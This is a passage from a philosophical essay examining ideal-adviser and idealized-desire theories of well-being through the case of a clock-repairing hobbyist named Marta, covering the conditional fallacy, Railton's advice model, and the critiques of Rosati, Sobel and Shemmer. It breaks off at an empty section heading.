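Suppose the idealized Marta, having lost her interest in clocks, wants the actual Marta to sing in a choir. She wants this for its own sake, as a parent may want music lessons for a child who gets nothing out of them. The actual Marta has tried singing and finds nothing appealing in it. The versions of the constraint give different results for clocks and for singing. In the table, "Yes" means only that a version doesn't rule the thing out.

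| Version | Can repairing clocks be good for Marta? | Can singing be good for her? |
|---|---|---|
| Railton's remark | Not if being "rational and aware" would remove everything that attracts her to it | Yes, if the stripped Marta counts as rational and aware |
| Dorsey, if actual valuing counts | Yes, she values it | No |
| Dorsey, if only the stripped self's valuing counts | No | Yes, if the stripped self values it |
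| Fanciullo | Yes, she enjoys it | No, it leaves her cold |
| Hawkins | Yes, she responds to it now | Not now, but joining could be a good choice if she would come to like it |
| Rosati | Yes, if she cares only what she would want when informed, and that includes clocks; no, if the relevant conditions include stripping and the stripped self wouldn't want clocks for her | No, if she doesn't care what her stripped self would want and her informed self wouldn't want singing for her; yes, if she does care |

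If the constraint counts only the attitudes Marta would have without her acquired desires, it prevents alienation in that hypothetical self rather than in Marta as she is. It rules out clock repair, which she loves, as good for her, but allows singing, which she finds empty. Versions based on her actual responses avoid this problem, and so does Rosati's if Marta doesn't care what she would want without her acquired desires.

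Even these versions don't guarantee clocks a place in Marta's good, because each states only a condition that anything good for her must meet. Suppose the idealized Marta wants her to have friends, good food and long walks, all of which the actual Marta already enjoys and values, but has no wish for her to repair clocks. An account that counted only those three things as good for her would satisfy the versions that look at her actual responses, yet it would leave out the work she loves most. A critic who objects to this omission needs a stronger claim than Railton's, perhaps that whatever a well-informed person loves for its own sake is part of her good. Many subjectivists would gladly accept that claim, but a theorist who strips desires would reject it because it implies that repairing clocks, which Marta loves and is well informed about, is part of her good.

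## Do the imagined conditions change what is good for the person?

Marta could object to using the idealized Marta's wants as the standard for her own good without mentioning alienation. Giving someone complete information and then removing her learned desires changes her knowledge, tastes and plans as well as her judgment. So perhaps the idealized Marta's wants show only what would be good for the idealized Marta.

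If that is right, the account commits the conditional fallacy. Robert Shope named the fallacy in 1978 and found it in many areas of philosophy. As Southwood explains in *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, a theory commits it when it uses imagined circumstances to settle a question about the actual world and gets a wrong answer because the two differ. One of his examples is G. E. Moore's analysis of ability, on which a person is able to do whatever she would succeed in doing if she chose to. Susan Wolf describes a woman who is attacked on a dark street and is too frightened even to consider screaming. She would have screamed if she had chosen to, so Moore's analysis implies that she was able to. But we can imagine her choosing to scream only if we imagine her without the terror that made her unable to.

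### How the fallacy works

Theories that risk the fallacy have this form:

*P* holds if and only if *Q* would hold in condition *C*.

On a simple idealized-desire account, what is good for Marta is what she would want if she were fully informed and rational. The account can fail because becoming fully informed and rational might give her a want, or take one away, for reasons that have nothing to do with her actual good. It can also fail because the change might alter what is good for her.

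Suppose a woman wants to see a film tonight but doesn't know when it starts. It would be good for her to look up the time. Her fully informed self already knows the time and has no wish to look it up, so the simple account implies that looking it up would do the actual woman no good. Looking it up really would be pointless for the informed self, but the account is mistaken to apply her preference to someone who doesn't know the time.

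A defender can reply that looking up the time is only a means to seeing the film, and that the account was meant to cover only what is good in itself. But Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, points out that gaining information can be intrinsically in our interest, and a fully informed self would never want more information for itself. He also describes a taste that people are glad to have tried once but never want again. Someone who hasn't tried it has a reason to try it, but her informed self has already tried it and has no such reason.

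The simple account can also count too many things as good. Sobel borrows an example from James Griffin in which a person's informed self has a refined palate and prizes expensive wines that the actual person can't tell from cheap ones. It would be odd to conclude that the expensive wines are much better for the actual person.

### Asking for advice instead of an example

The standard repair keeps the idealized person but asks what she would want for her actual self. Michael Smith explains it with a squash player, adapted from a case of Gary Watson's. She has just lost badly and is so furious that she feels like hitting her opponent with the racquet. A fully rational version of her would want to walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player tried this, she would hit her opponent once she was within reach. She ought to leave the court and calm down instead.

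Smith distinguishes two ways of consulting the rational player:

- **The example model:** a person ought to do something if her fully informed and rational self would want to do it herself.
- **The advice model:** a person ought to do something if her fully informed and rational self would want the actual person to do it.

On the example model, the player should go and shake hands, but on the advice model, her rational self takes account of her temper and wants her to leave. Overton (1996), reviewing Smith's argument, explains that we should ask our better self what he would do if he were us, rather than imagine what we would do as him.

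Smith was writing about reasons for action, but Railton's ideal adviser had already made the same move for a person's good. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton calls the actual person A and the adviser A+, and his formula is roughly this:

Something is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want or seek it if A+ were about to be in A's actual condition and circumstances.

Railton illustrates the proposal with Lonnie, a tourist who feels ill and wants a glass of milk but doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk would make him feel worse, while water or another clear liquid would make him feel better. *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) emphasizes that these facts hold whatever Lonnie believes or wants. Lonnie's adviser knows them and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, even if the adviser isn't thirsty.

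Lonnie can also learn from experience. If he often falls ill on his travels and recovers after drinking something clear, he may start to want clear drinks when he feels ill, and eventually want them for their own sake. He would then have an acquired desire, as Marta does. Removing this desire from his adviser would do Lonnie little harm, because the adviser would still know that clear drinks relieve dehydration and that Lonnie wants to feel better. But Marta doesn't repair clocks to bring about something else, so an adviser who has stopped caring about clocks can't recommend repairing them just by working out what it leads to.

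The advice model can handle even a case that Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, devised as a problem for a different theory, on which a person's reasons depend on what she could conclude by reasoning soundly from her own motives. Emma has a brain condition that prevents her from reasoning soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can already reason soundly, even in a single case. Emma seems to have a reason to take the pill, but no version of her who could reason her way to taking it would want to swallow it. An adviser can avoid the pill herself and still want Emma to take it.

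### The adviser's own circumstances

Railton's formula still asks what A+ would want if he were in A's position, and this second "if" can cause trouble too. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, reports a counterexample from a class discussion. Someone's strongest desire is never to become stupider than he was, and he would rather die than decline. His adviser shares this desire but is vastly more intelligent. If the adviser thinks of himself as entering the actual man's condition, he is contemplating a catastrophic decline and wants to die. The actual man hasn't declined at all. (Sobel has a related worry, that an adviser might think his limited former self better off dead.)

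One solution in the same discussion is to fix what the desire refers to before idealizing the man. The adviser then sensibly wants him not to become stupider than he actually is. Another is to have the adviser suppose that he is, and always has been, in the man's condition. Either solution seems to work in this case, because the decline came only from comparing the two selves.

The adviser must also not affect the life she is assessing. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, criticizes Kate Manne's theory that a person has a reason to do something only if she would be motivated to do it after an ideal adviser had reasoned with her. Hyun describes a lonely woman who is so introverted that any conversation exhausts her for weeks. She has an excellent reason to call an old friend who is in town, but after talking with the adviser she would be too exhausted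 to want to call anyone. Railton's formula avoids this problem because his adviser only has to want something for the person, not talk to her.

Jussi Suikkanen uses the same separation in a theory of happiness. Some philosophers think that being happy depends on judging that your life matches your plan for it. This view has trouble with spontaneous people who have never made a plan. If we imagine such a person making one, we imagine her living in a way she would dislike. In *The advice models of happiness*, Suikkanen instead has an idealized version of her make the plan, based on her own cares and concerns, while the actual person goes on living without one.

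### What must the adviser take as given?

Robert Johnson doubts that the repaired theory still does what its defenders wanted. In a passage quoted in Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (2016), he objects that the advice model connects reasons to advice, not to motivation. The rational squash player wants the actual player to leave the court, but this doesn't imply that anyone, rational or not, wants to leave it. Johnson was defending the view that reasons must be tied to motivation, and he thought the advice model failed to capture that tie. The objection also matters for well-being, because idealized-desire accounts were attractive for basing a person's good on her own wants. An adviser's want for Marta is not one of Marta's wants, and it isn't about the adviser's own life either.

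Steven Arkonovich, who defends theories on which a person's reasons depend on what she would want after deliberating, makes a related criticism. He argues that adviser theories tend to commit an error closely related to the conditional fallacy. He thinks they can avoid it only by accepting the idea behind the deliberative theories, and so aren't a substantial improvement on them.

Tubert answers Johnson by tying the adviser more closely to the actual person. The adviser must take as given what the person can do and some of her desires. If Irina craves pickles, her adviser should count the craving as part of her circumstances. But if someone wants to drink from a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin, his adviser should disregard that desire.

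To tell these cases apart, Tubert distinguishes motivated from unmotivated desires. A motivated desire rationally depends on another desire, as when someone wants to catch the number 5 bus because she wants to go to the beach. If the bus doesn't go there, or she no longer wants to go, she should stop wanting to catch it. An unmotivated desire doesn't depend on one in this way, and the adviser has to respect it. Tubert still thinks we need an adviser, because we can't coherently ask what a sound reasoner would do in circumstances that include her not reasoning soundly.

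Marta's love of clocks tests this rule. Tubert notes that a motivated desire can linger after the desire behind it has gone, without the person noticing that it has lost its basis. Marta's case is different, because she knows that the pay stopped and wants to mend clocks anyway. Her desire was once motivated, but Tubert's distinction concerns what a desire depends on now, so it counts as unmotivated. Her adviser must therefore treat her love of clocks as a given.

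Shope makes a similar point about origins in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires* (1978). A belief that begins in prejudice can become rational if it later gains support from evidence. He complains that Brandt ignores the possibility of desires improving in the same way. He also thinks Rawls's and Brandt's definitions fail mainly because they define a rational desire by what would happen in imagined conditions.

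Tubert's rule protects Marta's clocks, but the advice model itself does not. Railton's formula contains no such rule, and it does not even clearly require the adviser to keep the person's basic aims. The 2007 blogger at first assumed that it did, since Railton gives the adviser only information and skill in choosing means. But he reports that Railton, when asked, replied that a flood of new information might change what someone ultimately wants. If so, Marta's adviser could lose her love of clocks while becoming an adviser.

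### Shemmer's four readings

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, thinks Railton's formula leaves unclear what it means for an adviser to want someone else to want something. Suppose John wants his neighbour to clean their common path more often. We can't infer from this what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, an adviser might want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self. We should conclude that he perversely wants his actual self to suffer, not that hard work is good for that self.

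Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the formula circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and the formula is supposed to explain what that is. Shemmer instead requires that the advice be reasonable and respect the person's autonomy, and that the procedure give a definite answer. Respecting autonomy means at least that the person, or someone she has good reason to trust, could in principle see why the advice makes sense.

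He then tests four readings of the formula on the case of a man about to drink what he thinks is gin. It is actually bitter lemonade, which the man dislikes.

1. *The adviser wants the man to lose his desire for the drink immediately.* Since the man has learned nothing new, he would suddenly find himself not wanting a drink that he had every reason to want. Shemmer thinks it would be crazy to want this for someone, except when the stakes are very high.
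2. *The adviser imagines that the man has all the adviser's information.* The change of desire now makes sense, but the man has become just like his adviser. Whatever is good for the adviser is then good for him, which is what the formula was meant to avoid.
3. *The adviser imagines that the man knows what the adviser wants him to want.* If the man trusts the adviser, he can change his mind without any mysterious leap. But this reading doesn't tell us how the adviser should decide what to want for him, so John's problem returns.
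4. *The adviser may want only those desires that it would be rational for the man to adopt on learning of the advice.* There must be a justification that the man, or someone he could reasonably trust, would be able to follow.

Shemmer considers only the fourth reading coherent and determinate. It handles the gin drinker well, because evidence about the glass, together with his own tastes, gives him a reason to put it down. It has difficulty when the advice is based on an experience the person hasn't had.

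Suppose someone has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and her adviser has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that the adviser can't justify recommending vanilla, because tasting it caused the new preference without giving the adviser a reason connected to anything the actual person already wants. The adviser might say that vanilla gives a kind of delight that she has felt before and wants again, but nobody else could check that the two delights are alike. The adviser's preferences may also keep changing, because each moment of life is a new experience, and then the advice wouldn't give a definite answer about what is good for her.

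A man in the mood for an action film sees the latest Bond film and has a terrible time, though he would have loved a drama. It seems obvious that the drama would have been better for him. But he wanted a good action film and the Bond film was one, so nothing he could have learned beforehand would have justified changing his plan. On the fourth reading, then, his adviser couldn't reasonably have wanted him to want the drama. Shemmer concludes that we must either give up this kind of account or revise our intuitions about well-being.

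The fourth reading favors Marta. An adviser who had lost interest in clocks would have to show Marta, or someone she trusts, why it makes sense for her to want something else. Saying "I dwelt on how I came to like clocks, and the liking went away" would not be enough. But the same restriction excludes pineapple from Sobel's good, since he would love it only after tasting it and has no present desire that points towards it. Pineapple was one of the cases that made correcting desires attractive. A defender could say that Sobel already wants tasty food and that pineapple is a means to it, but Shemmer would ask how anyone could verify that it will taste good to Sobel.

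The fourth reading also protects desires that we may not want to protect. Shemmer describes a man full of hatred for gay people whose adviser has become happier and more open after two weeks on an island with a gay man. The adviser thinks the actual man's prejudices are holding back his happiness, but he can't justify this in terms the man has reason to accept. The worry seems to fit what Southwood calls the "concessional fallacy", the opposite of the conditional fallacy. A theory commits it when it goes wrong because the imagined conditions are too much like the actual ones and make concessions to features that shouldn't count.

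Eric Wiland argues in *Good advice and rational action* that we cannot know what our fully rational selves would advise, and that we take advice only from other people. An ideal adviser's wants could still determine a person's good, since that good may be hard to know. But Wiland's argument makes it harder to defend the formula by saying that we ordinarily trust good advice.

### When only the wanting is useful

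Sobel raises a different problem in a footnote. An adviser may want someone to want a thing because the desire itself would be useful, rather than the thing. Suppose a lonely widower would make friends at the allotments if he became determined to win the prize for the village's largest marrow. His adviser would want him to want the prize. Winning it might do nothing for him, but if his good is whatever his adviser wants him to want, the prize is part of it.

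Sobel suggests asking what kind of life the adviser wants the person to have. The widower's adviser wants him to have a life with friends, and the marrow is a means to it. This change also weakens Shemmer's objection to the first reading. An adviser can want the gin drinker's evening not to include bitter lemonade without wanting his desires to change inexplicably. But it doesn't solve the problem of John and his neighbour, because an adviser could still want someone to have a certain life for reasons unrelated to that person's good.

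An idealized-desire account might still count repairing clocks as good for Marta, but for the wrong reason. Her adviser, who has no interest in clocks, might still want her to keep repairing them because the hobby gets her up in the morning. The repairs would then count as useful to Marta, like the widower's marrow, but not good in themselves.

### Marta's Saturday

Suppose Marta can either repair a clock on Saturday or go to a concert. Her enjoyment would be, say, 8 for the repair and 3 for the concert. Her adviser counts both figures but also has her own views about what a good Saturday for Marta would contain. The adviser has come to love music while learning about other lives, so she adds 10 to the concert. Before stripping, she also loves clocks and adds 6 to the repair.

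| | Clock repair | Concert |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's own enjoyment | 8 | 3 |
| Adviser's addition before stripping | 6 | 10 |
| **Total before stripping** | **14** | **13** |
| Adviser's addition after stripping | 0 | 10 |
| **Total after stripping** | **8** | **13** |

The adviser narrowly favours the repair before her acquired desires are removed and clearly favours the concert afterwards, although nothing about Marta, the clock or the orchestra has changed.

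Let *m* be the weight that the adviser adds for music and *c* the weight she adds for clocks. She favours the concert when 3 + *m* is greater than 8 + *c*, so *m* − *c* must be greater than 5. If *c* is 6, *m* must be greater than 11. If her desire for clocks is stripped away, *c* is 0 and *m* only has to be greater than 5. So if *m* is between 5 and 11, stripping alone reverses the verdict. If *m* is below 5, she favours the repair either way.

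The adviser learned to love music, just as Marta learned to love clocks. If the theorist removed both desires, *m* and *c* would both be 0 and repair would win by 8 to 3. The concert wins only because the theorist removes one learned desire and keeps the other. There may be a good reason to treat them differently, for instance that the love of music came from knowing what music is like and the love of clocks came from wanting money, but the advice model doesn't supply that reason.

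Tubert's rule would change the calculation. Under it, the adviser has to work from Marta's own unmotivated desires, so the 6 for clocks stays. If Marta has no desire that supports the 10 for music, the 10 is dropped, leaving repair with 14 and music with 3. A theorist could also tell the adviser to count only Marta's enjoyment, which gives repair 8 and music 3. But then the adviser's desires would make no difference, and the theory would be a form of hedonism.

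The advice model removes the error of treating the idealized person's life as if it were the actual person's. Marta's ignorance, her eyesight and the pleasure she takes in clocks remain facts about her, so the 8 survives stripping. But in the schema, *Q* is now what the adviser wants for Marta, and the adviser still forms that want in condition *C*. If *C* includes losing the love of clocks, the 6 disappears. The adviser knows that Marta loves clocks, but she no longer shares the desire that led her to give that love any weight of its own.

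A theorist who favours stripping can deny that this is a fallacy. If the desire for clocks was a mistake, then dropping the 6 corrects the total. The schema can't show who is right, because a theory commits the conditional fallacy only if its result is wrong, and Marta and the theorist disagree about whether the concert really is better for her.

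## Why should a person accept the verdict of someone so unlike her?

Marta's adviser wants her to spend Saturday at the concert, but Marta would rather stay in and mend a clock. If she refuses to go, she may have any of three complaints in mind:

- What the adviser wants doesn't move her.
- Getting what the adviser wants for her wouldn't benefit her.
- There is no single adviser, either because different informed versions of her would want different things for her or because nobody could know enough to do the job.

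Any of these complaints can be true without the others, though critics of idealized-desire accounts often treat them as one. A boy terrified of the dentist may be unmoved by the news that a filling would help him, even though it would. Someone who reveres her ideal self might eagerly follow its advice and gain nothing from it. A woman's informed selves might disagree with one another even though each recommends a life she would love.

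Two articles contain the best-known versions of this objection. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) calls the full-information approach "unworkable", largely because he doubts that anyone could serve as the adviser. Six months later, Connie Rosati argued that a person may not care what her adviser wants, and then that the idea of such an adviser is incoherent.

### Feelings the person doesn't have

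Full information, as Rosati understands it, includes knowing in imagination what each possible life would be like. Norlin (1995) reviewed her article and describes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's good must connect with what she cares about.
2. Her adviser must fully understand every life open to her, including how it would feel.
3. Only someone with emotional capacities that the person lacks could understand some of those lives.
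4. Those capacities may lead the adviser to want things that leave the person cold, and the person may not care what such an adviser wants.
5. So the adviser may want something for her that has no connection with what she cares about. A full-information account counts it as good for her, but by step 1 it isn't.

Suppose a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. Her adviser must empathize with them to grasp how this makes them feel, and an adviser who empathizes will probably want her to stop. But the woman has no empathy, so the adviser's wish may mean nothing to her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and whose imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants her to order black bottom pie.

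Rosati's argument needs a version of the example in which the woman's friends put up with her bluntness and she loses nothing she cares about. If her bluntness is driving away friends she would miss, the adviser can tell her so, and she has a reason of her own to listen. The argument also depends on step 1, a form of the alienation constraint, and Sarch rejects all of Rosati's arguments for the idea behind it.

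Even without step 1, the woman could accept every fact about what her better-informed self would want and still ask why it matters.

Railton's answer, as Zhuang reconstructs it, is partly psychological. He claims that when a person learns that her idealized self would not support one of her desires, she does count this against acting on it. Norlin also treats the question as empirical, but leaves it open. Railton's claim is surely true of most people who learn that there is bleach in the glass, but it is less obviously true of the blunt woman, whom a theory meant to determine everyone's good must also cover.

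Rosati wasn't sure how much her argument proved. She imagines a person who protests that the fully informed self is "not really her", and replies that the two needn't be the same person in the ordinary sense. In a passage that Shemmer quotes, she allows that we can grant the adviser authority as long as the informed standpoint "speaks to those concerns that led us to seek" it. If I consult a better-informed version of myself because I'm afraid of choosing the wrong career, and that version knows how each career would turn out, it can address my concern, and its strange new capacities don't seem to matter much.

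This concession helps defend an adviser who has only gained information, but it does little for one who has also lost her acquired desires. Marta might ask her adviser whether close work is ruining her eyes, or whether she would enjoy something else even more. The adviser can answer both questions while still caring about clocks. Marta never asked what she would want if she stopped caring about them. The other clock repairer, who suspects that her hobby is left over from a job she hated, might ask that. But most people don't suspect most of their learned desires in this way, so removing those desires usually strengthens this complaint.

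Rosati also worried, as Shemmer mentions in a note, that becoming fully informed changes a personality so much that it might introduce traits we would find repugnant. Stripping away acquired desires can have the same effect by removing traits. Suppose a man became patient with children because he once earned money as a babysitter. If the theorist removes that patience because of where it came from, the man's adviser will be colder than he is, and he might reasonably decline to take advice about his family from such an adviser.

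### What sort of person to be

The blunt woman might wish she were kinder. Rosati thought that full-information accounts couldn't deal properly with such wishes, because they identify a person with her current motives, and her ideals for herself can conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a personal ideal is itself one of her motives. The account can therefore count the woman's wish to be kinder along with her taste for plain speaking.

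If so, her adviser's empathy is no longer alien to her, because she already wants to acquire it herself, and she has a reason to take an empathetic adviser seriously. Step 4 of Rosati's argument would then apply only to people who lack some emotional capacity and have no wish to acquire it. Such people certainly exist, but they are a smaller group than the argument first seemed to cover.

The same reply protects Marta if she has ideals about clocks. Perhaps she wants to be someone who can get a broken clock working again. An adviser who leaves this out has failed to consult one of her motives, and a defender who relies on Beaulieu's reply can't dismiss that motive merely because she learned it.

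Beaulieu also answers the worry that becoming informed would change a person's motives too much, arguing that the changes would be beneficial. That is plausible when a woman gains some insight into her friends, but a defender has to say by what standard the changes are beneficial. On a full-information account, the adviser's wants are supposed to determine what benefits the woman. If we can't say whether becoming the adviser was good for her until she has become the adviser, Beaulieu takes for granted the adviser's authority, which Rosati questioned. A defender could appeal instead to the person's own ideals, which works for the woman who wants to be kinder but not for Marta, who has no wish to lose her interest in clocks.

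### Galaxy Joe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more extreme example, which concerns what is valuable relative to a person rather than well-being in particular. No human brain could hold full information, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy.

Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing around among tiny mirror-like machines. He says it's kind of like happiness and tries comparing it to abstract jazz, but he can't explain to Carlsmith what is good about it. When Carlsmith asks whether any of it is conscious, the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could create this world or one of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see the appeal of the puppies, but Galaxy Joe tells him gravely that choosing them would be a ridiculous mistake.

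By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced him, but the process might either show him something precious or just turn him into a creature with other tastes. He raises the same doubt about a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel might regard it as brainwashing, even though she would think it had opened her eyes if she read it. Carlsmith concludes that our hypothetical selves have authority over us only if we choose to give it to them.

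Galaxy Joe is hard to dismiss because he knows so much more than Carlsmith, and his strange enthusiasm could be a response to something Carlsmith can't see. The stripped Marta's indifference to clocks, by contrast, is ordinary. Marta has met plenty of people who don't care about clocks, and she has never thought they had discovered something.

A follower of Brandt could reply that the stripped Marta has faced the facts about clocks more vividly than Marta's bored neighbours have. If this made the stripped Marta lose interest, Marta should at least ask which facts they were. Suppose the relevant fact is that Marta used to earn money by mending clocks and no longer does. Marta already knows this, so she has no reason to think that the stripped Marta has noticed anything she missed. She therefore has less reason to defer to the stripped Marta on this point than Carlsmith has to defer to galaxy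 Joe.

### Would the adviser's choice benefit her?

Shemmer describes an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics, enjoys proving difficult theorems, and would love to spend an afternoon on a hard problem. That desire has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well, since the labourer would only be staring at symbols. He might greatly admire his informed self and be eager to imitate him. If he has a complaint, it is that the mathematics would do him no good.

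Railton's advice model is supposed to avoid such results, but Zhuang argues that the problem returns when we ask how the adviser's wants for the actual person get their content. David, feeling miserable in a foreign country, is about to turn on the radio, where there is only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. His idealized self would want him to want to go. Zhuang stipulates that music is intrinsically good for David and asks how we could tell what his idealized self would want. Each of the available answers, in Zhuang's view, costs Railton something:

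- If we can't tell, David's good rests on personal desires that the account leaves unexplained. Zhuang thinks that the account may then be circular, since what is good for David comes down to what he thinks is good for him.
- If we can tell because David already loves music, then his good depends on his present state of mind. Railton wanted it to be independent of what David thinks. This answer also fails for people who have never heard music but would love it.
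- If we can tell because the idealized David would become a music lover, then the actual David may have no feeling for music at all. It is hard to see why he should go to a festival that he won't enjoy.

The charge of circularity is the weakest part of the trilemma. There can be a fact about what David's idealized self would want even if we don't know it, and David's opinion of his own good needn't be what makes it a fact. Railton's defence addresses this point. Metapsychology's review of his collected essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*, stresses that facts about the actual person determine what the idealized self would want for him. David has a certain ear, memory and set of dispositions to respond to sounds, whether or not anyone has discovered them.

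This defence also helps with David's present state of mind. On Zhuang's own account of Railton, independence means that the facts don't depend on our *opinions*. David's disposition to enjoy music is part of his psychology, but it isn't an opinion. He could be wrong about it, as Sobel was about pineapple. So Railton can let David's good depend on this disposition and still hold that it is independent of David's opinions.

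The objection about the indifferent David is harder to answer, but it can be read in two ways. Perhaps David has no feeling for music now but would be delighted at the festival. Then the festival, like the pineapple, seems good for him. Or perhaps he would stand in a field for three hours and feel nothing, because it took years of musical education to turn his idealized self into a fan. In that case the festival seems useless to him, and Railton needs some reason to think the adviser wouldn't recommend it. Zhuang adds that even a fan may not care about music for itself, since some people go to concerts for the atmosphere.

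In all these examples the adviser has *gained* something, such as empathy, mathematics or an ear for music, and may therefore recommend things that the actual person can't enjoy. A person can often discover such a mistake by trying the recommendation. David can walk over to the festival and leave if he is bored, and the labourer can sign up for an evening class.

An adviser stripped of acquired desires is liable to make a different mistake, leaving out things that already benefit the person. Trying those things won't correct the mistake. Marta has mended clocks happily and well for years, and her adviser knows this but still gives her love of the work no weight of its own. Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes the intuition behind desire-based accounts as the thought that the goals by which we judge a life must not be completely alien to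 the person's own. Stripping away acquired desires makes it easier to violate this requirement by omission. It needn't make the adviser's positive recommendations any worse, since Marta would enjoy the concert as much as before.

### Could anyone know every life from the inside?

Sobel's 1994 objections concern the adviser's ability to advise well. As crazy88 explains, two of them rest on the claims that some lives can be judged only by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, a monk's life will not feel the same to someone who remembers twenty years as a gambler.

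The adviser might live the possible lives one after another and remember them all, but then she can't live most of them as the actual person would. If a great surprise is central to a life, such as finding out at forty that one has a twin, it will surprise the adviser only the first time she lives through it. Sobel therefore thinks it would be better to give her amnesia after each life and restore all her memories at the end.

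His first objection to this arrangement is that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, especially for someone whose outlook includes hundreds of other lives. The gambler's thrill at the table may look merely sad to an adviser who also remembers being the monk, and she may no longer be able to judge what it was worth to the gambler. His second objection is that the process might drive the adviser insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but crazy88 points out that perhaps nobody could stay sane through this and still resemble the actual person closely enough to set the standard for that person's good.

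The pseudonymous writer gwern, summarizing Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism*, dismisses the worry about madness as obvious anthropomorphism. That would be a good reply if the adviser could be any sufficiently powerful mind, but on an idealized-desire account she must be a version of a particular human being. The more human weaknesses the theorist removes, the less the adviser's wants have to do with Marta's, and the more easily Marta can dismiss the adviser's verdict as irrelevant to her.

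Sobel's remaining objection about experience is that the adviser might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. Having experienced a much better life, the adviser may see an ordinary one as we would see our own life after an accident that left us with severe brain damage. Sobel worries that she will judge the person's life by how far it falls below hers, rather than by how good it is for the person living it. He does not deny that death could sometimes be good for someone.

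We could tell the adviser to compare the person's possible lives only with one another. That would stop her from judging them against her own advantages, but she would still have to decide whether the best of them was better than nothing. Sobel's adviser undervalues an ordinary life because she has known better ones. Stripping creates a similar danger, since a stripped adviser may undervalue that life because she has stopped caring about what fills it. Someone who spends most of her days on learned pleasures, such as crosswords and birdwatching, could look rather badly off to her.

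### An adviser with no character of her own

Rosati has another argument, which doesn't depend on amnesia and which Norlin explains by contrasting two choices. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but when she decides whether to live attentively and sympathetically or in "resolute obtuseness", she also decides which of her sensibilities will grow and which will wither. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so like a chameleon, in Norlin's phrase, that she had no independent personality on which to base a preference.

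Norlin replies that Rosati never shows that such an adviser is impossible and can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. According to gwern, Beaulieu thinks a good enough memory would let the adviser appreciate conflicting points of view. She wouldn't have to be sympathetic and obtuse at the same moment, just as someone can compare two flavours of ice cream without having both in his mouth at once.

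In a master's thesis, Stephen Campbell describes how the adviser could rank lives. She compares them two at a time and judges which was more satisfying. A life scores two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. This gives an order even when some lives are too close to tell apart. Suppose she can't tell life X from life Y, or Y from Z, but can tell that X is more satisfying than Z. Then X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1. Campbell accepts that the ranking won't be perfectly precise, and says that our everyday comparisons aren't either.

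This answer works for Campbell's adviser, who reports how satisfying each life felt and so could be a chameleon with no preferences of her own. But Railton's adviser has to *want* one life for Marta more than another. If she can feel the full appeal of both sympathy and obtuseness, her preference between them has to come from her character. The satisfaction scores alone don't settle it, since plenty of people would rather be sympathetic even if obtuseness were more comfortable.

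Another reply is that the adviser doesn't need to have lived the lives she judges. According to gwern's report of his 2006 dissertation, Anton Tupa argues that she could judge a life correctly from propositional knowledge, without ever taking up its point of view. He doubts that knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense". This would leave her own character intact. The reply is less convincing for pineapple, because whether Sobel wants any seems to depend on knowing how it tastes.

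Gwern replies that Sobel demands an adviser who never makes a mistake, and that this demand would defeat every moral theory, since we can always invent a case that a decision-maker can't resolve, for instance by making everything depend on a mathematical question that no computer could settle. So gwern would allow the adviser to be fallible. But on an idealized-desire account, something is good for Marta only because the adviser wants it, so it isn't clear what the adviser could be mistaken about. Crazy88 remarks that gaps in an adviser's experience might be fatal to a theory that defines a person's good, even if they are tolerable in a method for discovering it.

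Removing Marta's acquired desires makes the problem of the missing character worse. An adviser who has experienced every life has too many points of view to form a preference, and Marta's settled loves might have given her a stable one. Marta likes small mechanisms, quiet rooms and finishing what she starts, and she learned most of these preferences. Without them, the adviser may have little basis for choosing except hunger, comfort and whatever desires she acquired while experiencing other lives.

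### Knowing less

Norlin thinks that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. We could instead require her to know everything that *she* is capable of knowing. The blunt woman's adviser then wouldn't need an empathy that the woman can't have, and nobody would have to be a chameleon. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept such an account. Rosati describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person has the available information and isn't in emotional distress. In a passage that gwern quotes, Mark Murphy also suggests that a theory that requires less information might escape both Rosati's and Sobel's criticisms.

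The most promising reply to the charge that no adviser could exist is to require only that the adviser be somewhat better informed than the person, since people often do become better informed. This also keeps the adviser close enough to the person that the adviser's wants are likely to matter to her. The reply works well for the cases of the bleach, the doomed marriage and Sobel's ignorance of how pineapple tastes.

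Limiting the adviser to what the person is capable of knowing creates a problem, because a person's limits may be part of what is wrong with her life. A man may have been suspicious of everyone for so long that he can't picture trusting a friend. If his adviser knows only what he is capable of knowing, she can't picture it either, and may not want it for him. A theorist could reply that the man is capable of learning to trust, given a few good years. But then "capable" covers whatever a person could know after being changed in the right way, and the adviser may again be very unlike him.

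Limiting the adviser's information also doesn't prevent stripping. Brandt's treatment can use facts that Marta already knows, repeated often and vividly, so it doesn't require a vast intellect. An account could therefore satisfy Norlin with its modest information condition and still produce an adviser with no interest in clocks.

### Too many advisers

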